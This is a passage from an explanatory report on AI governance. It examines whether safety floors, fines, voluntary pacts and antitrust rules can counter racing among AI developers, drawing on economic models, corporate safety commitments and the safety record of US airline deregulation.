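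The common rule looks far better than the safety floor partly because Gan allows it to last so long. Reaching 6% requires stretching the takeoff period to almost six years. If the rule may delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, the best result is 47%, not far below the 53.6% from the higher safety share. A government that could hold every company back for only a year would therefore have reason to use both.

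One lab can't achieve much alone. If one of the three slows to the common-rule pace, the other two cut their capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Gan finds that labs would slow to that pace without the rule if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

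Gan doesn't vary the number of labs under the higher safety share, so the paper doesn't directly test whether the floor neutralizes the effect of adding labs. But with a 25% safety share, three labs already spend the other 75% on capability and nothing on their customers, so a fourth lab couldn't make them go any faster. If total danger at a given speed stays the same, the fourth lab would add no risk, whereas it adds six points at the original safety share. This holds only because labs in the model lose no revenue when they abandon their customers. Finding out whether the floor also narrows the larger gap in risk between two labs and three would take a new calculation.

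Gan's percentages illustrate a scenario and don't estimate the real danger. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average rather than 65%. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

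The model also can't show companies cutting safety work under pressure, because Gan fixes that work in advance. Teams in Armstrong's race can sacrifice only safety, so a floor restrains them directly, whereas Gan's labs can only hurry, which a floor still allows. Real developers can do both, so the benefit of a floor depends on how easily they can switch between the two. Gan's paper is a single preprint, and its finding that a floor lowers risk without removing the reason to hurry deserves more trust than its percentages.

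### A floor on only part of the supply chain

Many companies that sell AI products don't train the models inside them. A travel agency's chatbot, for example, may run on a frontier developer's model that the agency has adapted. A law can set a safety floor for the developer, for the companies that adapt its model, or for both.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a safety floor on downstream companies alone could reduce safety. In its basic model, one developer and one downstream company first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then brings the product to some level of safety, and the downstream company can raise it further. Revenue rises with the product's final safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of its own improvement, so twice the improvement costs four times as much.

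In a simple example, the developer and the downstream company split the revenue equally, and the other constants are all 1. With no law, the developer brings safety to 0.25 on an arbitrary scale, and the downstream company raises it to 0.5. The developer receives revenue of 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the downstream company's product to reach a safety level of 0.4. The developer can leave all the safety work to the downstream company, which will comply because it still makes a small profit. The developer's revenue falls to 0.2, but it has no costs, so its profit rises. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the legal minimum.

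Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety in this example. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this kind, and as long as both companies receive some of the revenue, there is always a floor below the unregulated level of safety that would lower safety.

Floors on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the downstream company must then reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both would have liked to do this without a law, but once the developer had done its part, the downstream company would have earned more by doing less than it had promised. The law lets each rely on the other, so companies have a selfish reason to ask for regulation even when they have no competitors.

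*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models one developer and several downstream companies that compete with one another. In this model, a safety floor for the downstream companies changes nothing if it is below what they would do anyway, and a higher floor never reduces safety.

Two differences in the assumptions account for much of the disagreement. One is when the companies bargain. In the 2025 model they agree on shares before the developer does any safety work, so it keeps its full share even if it leaves all the work to its partner. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. An AI model that needs a lot of extra safety work is worth less to its buyers, so a developer that neglects safety receives a lower fee.

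The other difference is the cost of safety work. In the 2025 model, each further improvement costs more than the last, and the downstream company doesn't make up for the developer's neglect unless a law forces it to. Tsoy assumes that each additional batch of safety data costs the same, so downstream companies buy enough to reach the level they want, whatever the developer has done, and a floor below that level makes no difference. Tsoy also points to competition between downstream companies, which the earlier model leaves out.

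Which model fits better probably depends on the contract. A company that pays for access to a finished AI model is closer to Tsoy's buyers, while a partner that agrees to share revenue before training starts is closer to the 2025 model. A floor that binds the developer avoids the problem in both models, although Tsoy warns that a very strict floor could drive the developer out of the market.

Competition also works differently in Tsoy's model, because accidents cost the downstream company that causes them. A safer product gives a company an advantage over its rivals, so competition usually leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Adding more companies can still reduce safety at first, because each earns less and invests less in safety. With enough of them, the developer can earn so much from a safer model that its own investment raises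 safety again.

This is a reason to be careful about applying race models to every part of the AI industry. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. The model is about harms that companies can expect to pay for, such as their chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice.

### Minimum quality or a minimum wait

A safety floor can require a product to meet a minimum standard or require a company to wait before releasing it. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares these requirements in a model where two firms choose when to release a product. Longer development makes the product better and safer, but the first firm to release gets the larger share of the market. Each firm would like to wait longer but fears that its rival will release just before it does.

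In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release takes 70% of the market. Competition leads the firms to release at time 0.38, in arbitrary units, when their products have reached about 32% of their maximum quality. A monopolist would wait until 2.40. The best time for society is 2.64, when quality is about 93%. Adding more firms makes the release earlier, because the firms that release later share the rest of the market, but each extra firm has a smaller effect than the last.

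In this model, a law requiring 93% quality would produce the best result for society. No firm could release earlier, and none would gain by waiting longer, since even a monopolist would have released by then. Qi states this result for two firms, but the same reasoning applies to ten. An enforced floor would therefore fully neutralize the effect of the number of firms on the time of release.

The floor works well in Qi's model because firms compete only over when to release, which is what the floor controls. Qi also treats quality and safety as the same thing, so further development always makes a product less dangerous. Gan, by contrast, assumes that danger rises with capability. If Gan is right, a firm could pass a quality test with a more dangerous product.

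Qi also considers a tax equal to the harm that a release does to society. The tax makes firms account for that harm, but each still fears being beaten by a rival. It moves the release from 0.38 to 0.78 and achieves 54% of the possible improvement in social welfare. The floor does better because it stops firms from acting on that fear.

Qi claims that a mandatory delay would make products worse. Suppose a firm must announce that its product is ready, stop developing it and wait a fixed period before release. According to Qi, firms would announce earlier to keep their place in the race, so the public would get less developed products.

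The paper's own algebra doesn't support this conclusion. A fixed wait delays revenue equally for the first and second firms, so it reduces the value of going first and the value of going second by the same proportion. It doesn't change when the two become equally attractive. Under Qi's assumptions, firms should announce when they would otherwise have released, and the same product should reach the public later.

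Qi accepts that a delay would improve quality if firms could keep working on their products while they waited. The paper, which is marked "preliminary and incomplete" and has not been peer reviewed, gives little reason to fear that a waiting period would make AI models worse. It does give a reason to let developers fix problems during a review, because a fixed wait without fixes uses up time and doesn't improve the model.

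### When a floor does harm

In all these models, a floor can be so strict that it does more harm than good. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when regulating an AI race would leave the racers worse off. Each team in their model either takes precautions or skips them. A team that skips them moves s times as fast but has a probability p of losing everything. Teams tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

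Suppose the prize is large and close. If every team skips precautions, they reach the prize s times as fast, but each has a probability p of losing its winnings. Their average return is therefore s(1 − p) times what it would be if all were careful, which is an improvement when p is less than 1 − 1/s. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, as in the laboratory race between human players, this limit is 33%. When the risk is lower than that, a law that forced every team to be careful would reduce their average earnings.

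When the risk p is above 33%, the teams would do better if all of them were careful, but a reckless team can still beat a careful one to the prize. With two teams, recklessness tends to spread as long as p is below 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Above that, recklessness is so dangerous to the team itself that carefulness spreads without a law. Regulation therefore helps two teams when the risk is between 33% and 78%.

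With five teams, the range in which regulation helps is 33% to 94%. The upper limit rises with the number of teams because it becomes more likely that at least one will be reckless and win. The lower limit doesn't depend on the number of teams. In this model, adding competitors therefore creates more situations in which a floor is useful without creating any in which it does harm.

Han and colleagues also include a chance that inspectors catch a team skipping precautions. If caught, the team loses its income for that round but can still win the race. When the prize is large and close, this penalty has almost no effect, even if the team also loses its income in later rounds. A floor in such a race would need a penalty that put the prize at risk, for example by stopping the team from releasing its model.

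If the prize is far away, income along the way matters more, and careful teams do well without much regulation. Too much caution can even leave them worse off. Han and colleagues conclude that in some of these cases, less monitoring and more risk-taking would increase what they call social welfare.

That term is misleading when applied to policy, because it means the average payoff to the teams. Han and colleagues also try a version in which one team's disaster harms others, but only other competitors in the race. The calculation leaves out the public's losses. Suppose each disaster also cost the public nine times the value of the prize, and the public gained nothing from faster development. With the same speed advantage of 1.5, a rule requiring precautions would do more good than harm at any risk above about 3%, instead of 33%.

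## Can rivals coordinate on safety without a law?

If companies could keep a safety agreement among themselves, a legal floor would add little. They would have to stop one another from cheating, and economists have studied the same problem for decades among firms that keep prices high together. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) sets out the standard theory for the European Commission, which needed to know when a merger would make collusion easier. The same reasoning applies to a safety agreement.

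### Why more members make a pact harder to keep

Suppose n equal companies agree to test every model for six months. While they all comply, they share a profit of π each period, so each earns π/n. A company that skips the tests launches first and takes all of π for one period. The others then skip their tests too, and competition reduces everyone's profit to zero from then on.

Cheating pays unless companies care enough about later periods. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ (a small delta), which is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now. Keeping the pact is worth π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which adds up to π/(n(1 − δ)), while cheating is worth π. The pact therefore holds only if

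δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Each additional company in a safety pact makes cheating more attractive, because a cheater takes customers from more rivals and gives up a smaller share of future profits. Two companies can keep the pact if each values a dollar of next period's profit at 50 cents or more today. With five companies the minimum is 80 cents, and with ten it is 90 cents.

If a period lasts a year, 90 cents corresponds to investors who demand a return of about 11%. Plenty of companies are that patient, so having many competitors need not break a pact by itself. It is more likely to break one when companies can also cheat in secret or win by a sudden breakthrough. The table extends Ivaldi and colleagues' two-firm formulas for these cases to five and ten firms.

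| Number of companies | Lowest δ at which the pact holds | If cheating stays hidden for two periods | If each period brings a 10% chance of a decisive breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A company that can cheat for two periods before anyone notices collects the whole profit twice. In the last column, a breakthrough drives the other companies out of the market, so everyone has less future profit to protect. A pact among ten would then need a δ of 1, but any company that prefers money now to money later has a δ below 1. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that antitrust authorities can worry less about collusion in innovative markets, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI companies will restrain one another.

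Coordination is even harder when companies have unequal market shares. A company with a small share has the most to gain from cheating and the least to lose, and one with share s will comply only if δ is at least 1 − s. A developer with 5% of the market therefore needs a δ of at least 0.95, the same as in a pact among twenty equal companies. A group of three leading companies and one struggling follower may be less stable than a group of four equals.

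Laboratory markets show a similar effect of group size. Participants run firms and decide how much to produce, and they earn more if they all produce less. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, found more collusion in markets with two firms than with four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists other studies that mostly agree. In one, Fonseca and colleagues found that collusion increased when the number of firms fell from six to four, and again when it fell from four to two. In another, Waichman and colleagues found that pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant when the participants were managers. Both results come from markets where participants could not talk to one another. AI executives can, which should make a pact easier to reach but doesn't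 make cheating less profitable.

### What a fine has to achieve

A law changes the calculation because a company no longer has to fear its rivals' response. It has to fear the penalty. Suppose a company that breaks a legal minimum captures a prize of π. It would have earned π/n by complying, so it gains π(1 − 1/n). If officials catch a breach with probability p, the fine must be at least

π(1 − 1/n)/p.

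If the prize is $10 billion and officials catch half of all breaches, the fine must be at least $10 billion with two firms, $16 billion with five and $18 billion with ten. More competitors increase the temptation to cheat, but the fine never has to exceed π/p, which is $20 billion here, so a fixed penalty can deter cheating however many firms compete. A legislature can also raise a fine, but it can't make investors more patient.

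This advantage depends on inspectors still catching enough breaches when there are more firms to watch. If the staff who caught half the breaches at two firms had to watch ten, they might catch only one in ten, and the fine would have to be $90 billion to deter a breach. Few companies could pay that, and California's frontier AI law caps its fines at $1 million per violation. The power to block a release would deter firms more than a fine, as it would in Han and colleagues' race.

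### Two companies that slow down together

In the price-fixing model, a firm that cheats fears only its rivals' response, but an AI developer may also fear causing a disaster by moving too fast. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when this shared danger is enough to make two profit-seeking firms "pace", or advance no faster than safety research.

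The answer depends on how much firms gain by racing. Let α be the rate at which a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit, and β the rate at which it lowers the rival's. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. In the simplest version of the model, any firm that goes beyond the safe level exposes both to a constant risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. Pacing can last if the yearly risk is at least

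(1 − g)(α − β),

and a race can last if the risk is no more than

(1 − g)α.

Suppose that α is 20%, β is 10% and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. A firm that slows down alone gives up 10% a year in profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the firm gives up only 5%, because the rival takes less business from it. The thresholds are therefore 5% and 10%.

The firms race when the risk is below 5% a year, even though a 4% annual risk adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. They count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. More lucrative progress raises them, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

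Between 5% and 10%, the firms may settle into either pattern. Both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm with a small lead can expect 0.345 units of profit if it races, and 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing. If two firms are level and pace together, each can expect 0.4. Slowing down alone lowers the leader's expected profit by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to keep both firms racing.

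Above 10%, a firm no longer gains by racing at all times, even against a rival that always races. The leading firm does better by slowing down for a while, because the added safety is worth more than the lost ground.

In the middle range, a threat can sustain the pact. Each firm paces as long as the other has always paced, and races forever once the other races. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

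A safety pact works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and AI companies often have more advanced models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between building a model and revealing it. A firm that cheats during the delay builds a lead that its rival can never close, since both have the same top speed. A pact can survive the least delay when the risk is only just high enough to justify it. If the firms in the example above discount future profits at 15% a year, the longest delay a pact can survive under the formula is about one year when the risk is 5.5%, two years when it is 6% and nearly five when it is 7%.

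As a remedy, they suggest that an outside body such as METR, which tests frontier models, work inside the company as an "embedded evaluator" and track its unreleased research. A breach would then be discovered sooner.

The model has only two firms. With ten, each would have to watch nine others, and one firm racing in secret would bring back the danger, because the risk depends on whichever firm is furthest ahead.

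### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple worst, with 13%.

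Companies did well on promises that also served their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the test for sharing information with the government. Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. The later signatories were also different kinds of company, so the gap may not show that a pact weakens as it grows. Several of them largely don't develop models, so a promise to protect unreleased model weights hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better.

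These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security would score zero if it kept quiet about it, and it might have good reason to. The scores also can't show whether a company did anything that it wouldn't have done without the promise. This uncertainty is itself a weakness of the commitments, because a pact can't last unless its members can tell who is keeping to it. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so neither rivals nor the public had that information.

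Under the commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. By late 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

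*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The Seoul text has a flat promise not to proceed, but most of the frameworks say that the company "may consider" drastic steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate". It is often unclear who would decide.

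The low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. A framework that combined the best score on each criterion would reach only 54%, but that is three times the median, and at least one competitor had already committed to each part of it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models. A company may reason that its model adds little danger if a rival has already released something similar. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

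A company can adopt such a clause in good faith. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's threat to race if the other does keeps both of them slow. The threat works only if the rival knows what would trigger it. A vague comparison with "the industry" leaves that unclear, and it lets standards drift down as each company matches the laxest of the others.

The more rivals a company has, the more likely it is that at least one will weaken its safeguards and so release the company from its promise. Suppose, to take invented figures, that each rival independently has a 10% chance of weakening its safeguards in a given year. The company's chance of being released that year is then 10% with one rival, 34% with four and 61% with nine.

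In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its framework to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model behaves in much the same way. Leads in that model shrink as more teams join, so a promise that applies only to a company with a clear lead will apply less often in a crowded field.

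### The pledges of 2026

Later that year, people in the industry began to ask openly for coordination. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July appeal by employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,386 signatures by September. That month Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Fudenberg and Koh list Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among its supporters.

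Support for the idea was broader than the commitments that followed. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) described three steps in the essay: evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could shorten the time a company can race without being detected, so they are the right first step if Fudenberg and Koh are correct. They make a future agreement on speed easier to check, but they do not oblige a company to slow down.

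Six technology companies and President Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Its deadlines and external auditors improve on the unmonitored commitments of 2023, and it also covers a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. But the accord carries no penalties. In the formula for fines, auditors may raise the chance of catching a breach, but the expected fine is still zero. A company that breaks its word risks its reputation, its relations with the White House and perhaps a stricter law later. Those risks may be enough to make it hire an auditor, but they are less likely to make it delay a model worth billions of dollars.

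### When voluntary restraint can work

In Bueno de Mesquita's model and, more weakly, in Gan's, one company has a good reason to act first because its restraint also slows its rivals. A company can also start right away, while a legislature may take years, and lawmakers can learn from its early attempts which rules are practical. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one developer commits to a safeguard, the others find it harder to call that safeguard impossible.

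AI developers have started working together on a small scale. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's released models in 2025, and that year members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information. These arrangements were probably possible because neither requires a company to give up a lead.

The American nuclear industry is the most encouraging precedent. Its operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute inspects its members' plants and presses the weaker ones to improve. Operators had a strong reason to cooperate because a second accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

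AI companies may share that fear, but two other conditions made coordination easier in the nuclear case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute and could order a plant to close. American electricity companies were also mostly regional monopolies at the time, so an operator that spent an extra month on repairs didn't lose its customers to a faster one. The institute's record is therefore good evidence that an industry can help to enforce safety rules, but much weaker evidence that rivals in a race could do so by themselves.

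Brookings recommends a similar arrangement for AI and points to two other American bodies. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, enforces a code that the financial industry developed. An industry-led group sets standards to prevent blackouts on the electricity grid, and a federal energy regulator oversees it. In both cases the industry supplies the expertise and a government agency has the final say. Brookings also wants the market to reward companies that exceed the minimum.

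### How antitrust law limits a pact

A safety pact may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a court could easily see a coordinated pause as a cartel's agreement to restrict output. That suspicion is reasonable, because companies that jointly delay their models may make the public safer but may also spare themselves the expense of competing, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which they intended.

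A company takes less legal risk by acting alone. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. Stopping might count as a decision by one company, which Section 1 doesn't cover. But OpenAI would have to agree on terms with a rival to assist it, and Felstead warns that this could be an unlawful agreement between competitors.

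Joint research carries less antitrust risk under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, because courts weigh its benefits and successful plaintiffs recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. Shared safety tests could qualify, but a joint pause could not because the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Brookings notes that in 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies told companies that sharing technical information about cyberthreats was very unlikely to raise concerns. It wants similar reassurance for AI safety, but only for cooperation that does not affect prices, output or the intensity of competition, which would exclude an agreement to slow down.

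Legal uncertainty can stop companies from cooperating even where a court would eventually side with them. In December 2024, the same two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in their joint exercise, although tests before release would do more to prevent harm. He proposes that the agencies issue new guidelines, and that Congress permit temporary, reviewable limits on output when companies can tie them to a specific danger.

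A statute that sets a floor avoids most of this trouble. Section 1 applies to agreements, and companies that each obey the same law haven't agreed on anything with one another. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites the European Union's AI Act as an example of a law that raises safety practices in a coordinated way, through its duties on testing, mitigation and reporting. This protection covers only what the law requires. If a law required six months of testing and the companies privately agreed on nine, their agreement on the extra three months would be subject to Section 1. But since 1961 the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby together for laws that would restrain trade, so the companies could still jointly ask Congress to require nine months.

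## Did safety rules hold as airlines and drug makers faced more competition?

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Congress then removed these controls in stages. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1987), testimony by the audit office of Congress, notes that this deregulation did not change the safety role of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Airlines therefore faced much more competition under the same safety floor, which makes deregulation the closest thing to a natural test of neutralization.

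The number of airlines rose, but the size of the increase depends on which carriers are counted. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, gives 60 large jet carriers in 1978 and 148 in 1985. A narrower count of interstate airlines by GAO (1985) rose only from 30 in 1978 to 37 in 1984.

Flying became safer over the same years. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying*, finds 54% fewer accidents per million flights in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Rose also cites a calculation by Barnett and Higgins that a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, reports an average of 6.3 fatal accidents a year before deregulation and 3.8 a year after, even though people flew far more.

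These figures rule out a collapse in safety. They don't show that competition was harmless, because accidents might have fallen even faster without it.

### What would have happened anyway?

Accident rates had been falling for decades before 1978, so economists extended the old trend and checked whether later years fitted it. Rose used a trend from 1955 to 1977 and found that later rates fitted it, apart from slightly high rates in 1987–90. Savage used a trend from 1960 to 1978 and found later rates well above it.

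The choice of starting year probably explains much of this disagreement. By Savage's figures, accidents per departure fell by 0.4% a year in the 1950s, 5.6% in the 1960s, 8.2% in the 1970s and 2.1% in the 1980s. Leaving out the 1950s makes the earlier trend steeper and so harder to match in later years.

Technology is the main confounder. In the 1960s, jets replaced propeller aircraft and air traffic control improved. There was no comparable advance after 1980, and in 1996 the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s were still the main aircraft in the domestic fleet. Savage attributes the slowdown to this technological standstill and thinks it a stretch to blame the standstill on deregulation. For example, fuel became cheaper after 1980, so airlines would have had reason to keep their old jets with or without deregulation.

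The causes of accidents are better evidence of whether airlines responded to competition by skimping on maintenance. Oster and Zorn, whose work Rose reviews, found that equipment failures caused a shrinking share of accidents, whereas skimping should have made that share grow. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, accidents per departure fell by 54% at the established airlines, while those that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%. Another economist, Kennet, followed 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the airlines waited longer between visits to the repair shop, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

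The industry's later history also suggests that the number of airlines was not the main influence on safety. *Reshaping Competition Policy for the US Airline Industry* (Moss, 2025) reports that mergers halved the number of American carriers between 2001 and 2024. Yet *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) describes a dramatic improvement in safety over the industry's whole history. Safety improved both as airlines multiplied and as they merged. *Aviation safety in the age of liberalization*, by the same three researchers, found that safety also generally improved in other countries and regions that opened their airline markets, especially on scheduled services.

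### Did less profitable airlines have more accidents?

Competition could still have weakened safety by reducing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with data on 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate the next year was about 7% lower, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

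That estimate is only marginally significant. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety.

The link between profit and safety seems to come from smaller airlines. Among the smallest in the sample, one extra percentage point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reported safety incidents. Among the largest, higher profits did not clearly reduce accidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the FAA may watch them more closely. If closer inspection is the reason, the safety floor weakened the effect of financial pressure where inspectors enforced it well, but left smaller airlines more freedom to cut back on safety.

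Later studies disagree about this link. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* reviews a study by Raghavan and Rhoades, covering 1980 to 2002, whose results largely match Rose's. A Canadian study found that smaller airlines with higher margins had more accidents. *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, from BYU News, describes research on 133 American airlines, which were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than usual. An airline just short of its target may be more tempted to cut safety spending than one in serious trouble.

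None of these results directly measures the effect of adding a competitor. Profits also fall in recessions and when fuel prices rise, and an airline can face many rivals and still make money.

In a 1986 survey by their union, 10% of pilots said they were frequently pressured to fly with broken equipment when the rules forbade it, and another 40% said this happened sometimes. Savage acknowledges that the union had its own reasons to criticize deregulation, but the answers suggest that airlines tried to get around the safety rules even while accident rates stayed low.

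An airline that neglects safety may go unpunished for years. Passengers can compare fares and legroom but can't see how well pilots are trained, so an airline can spend less on training and still charge the same fare. Savage cites a study of American crashes from 1960 to 1985, which found that the airline involved lost only about 10–15% of one month's traffic. Because customers do so little to punish unsafe airlines, much of the burden of keeping airlines safe falls on the regulator.

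### New airlines and too few inspectors

The number of FAA inspectors did not grow with the industry. Savage reports four inspectors per airline in 1978 and 1.5 in 1985. If these ratios use the same count of airlines as above, the total number of inspectors fell only from about 240 to 222, and most of the drop in the ratio came from the new airlines.

Certifying newcomers took up the inspectors' time, and an FAA official later admitted that routine inspections were "mostly left undone". The agency reversed course in 1984 with large audits and heavy fines for well-known airlines. As in the earlier calculation of fines, a penalty deters less when the same staff have to watch more firms.

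Accidents did not rise during those years. Savage thinks the country was partly lucky that no airline on the verge of collapse had a major fatal crash. An airline that trained its crews well and bought good aircraft in better times may also stay safe for several years after it starts cutting spending, so a low accident rate can hide a decline.

Whether new airlines were more dangerous than established ones depends on the measure and the decade. In 1979–86, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines. But only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, from one accident each. Studies that count all accidents mostly found no difference, and one found that new airlines had less than half the accident rate of established ones. Its author suggested that the FAA examined newly certified airlines more closely.

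In 1991–95, new jet airlines had 7.6 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 5.1 at established airlines, but their pilots broke flight rules less often. These simple averages don't adjust for routes or aircraft.

ValuJet belonged to this second group. It began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had about 50 by spring 1996, most of them old. Outside companies did much of its maintenance. On 11 May 1996 a fire broke out in the cargo hold of one of its DC-9s, and the plane crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people aboard. A maintenance contractor had shipped used oxygen generators, which become very hot when triggered, without the required safety caps and with the wrong labels.

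The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed the contractor for mishandling the generators and ValuJet for poorly supervising its contractors. It also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold, and criticized the agency's monitoring of ValuJet's maintenance. FAA staff had reviewed ValuJet's record in February and suggested that the agency consider recertifying the airline. ValuJet kept flying until June, when the FAA stopped its operations.

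The crash shows two ways a safety floor can fail while it is still law. The existing rules on hazardous cargo went unenforced along a chain of contractors, and the fire rule for that type of hold was too weak. It relied on limiting the air supply to smother a fire, which could not work against generators that produced their own oxygen. GAO had warned in 1987 that the FAA was neither keeping its standards current nor making sure that airlines followed them. One crash can't show that fast-growing new airlines are generally unsafe, though, and an established airline could have used the same contractor.

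### Commuter airlines under weaker rules

Small airlines that connected minor airports to larger ones operated under less demanding federal rules. Savage estimates that flying with one in the late 1970s was at least six times as dangerous as flying with a large jet airline.

In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines. It raised the standards for pilot qualifications, training and maintenance, and required each aircraft to carry more equipment. Passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half from 1970–78 to 1979–85.

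Rose credits the new rules with a dramatic effect, because most of the improvement was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the rules addressed. Savage gives more credit to better aircraft. Piston engines powered about three quarters of the commuter fleet in 1978 but only a quarter in 1994, when most of the fleet had more reliable turboprops. Airlines had more passengers, partly because of deregulation, and bought larger aircraft to carry them, so competition may have helped make commuter flights safer.

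By the early 1990s the gap was much smaller. The table gives Savage's figures for 1992–96.

| | Stricter rules, mostly large jets | Commuter rules, 30 seats or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million flights | 2.98 | 4.41 |
| Accidents that killed someone, per million flights | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Passenger deaths, per million boardings | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Commuter flights still had three times as many fatal accidents per departure as jets, but the risk to each boarding passenger was only 46% higher. Jets serving small towns had made more stops on the way, and each stop added a landing and a takeoff. Savage reports that commuter airlines were about 20% riskier than the jet services they had replaced, once those extra stops are counted.

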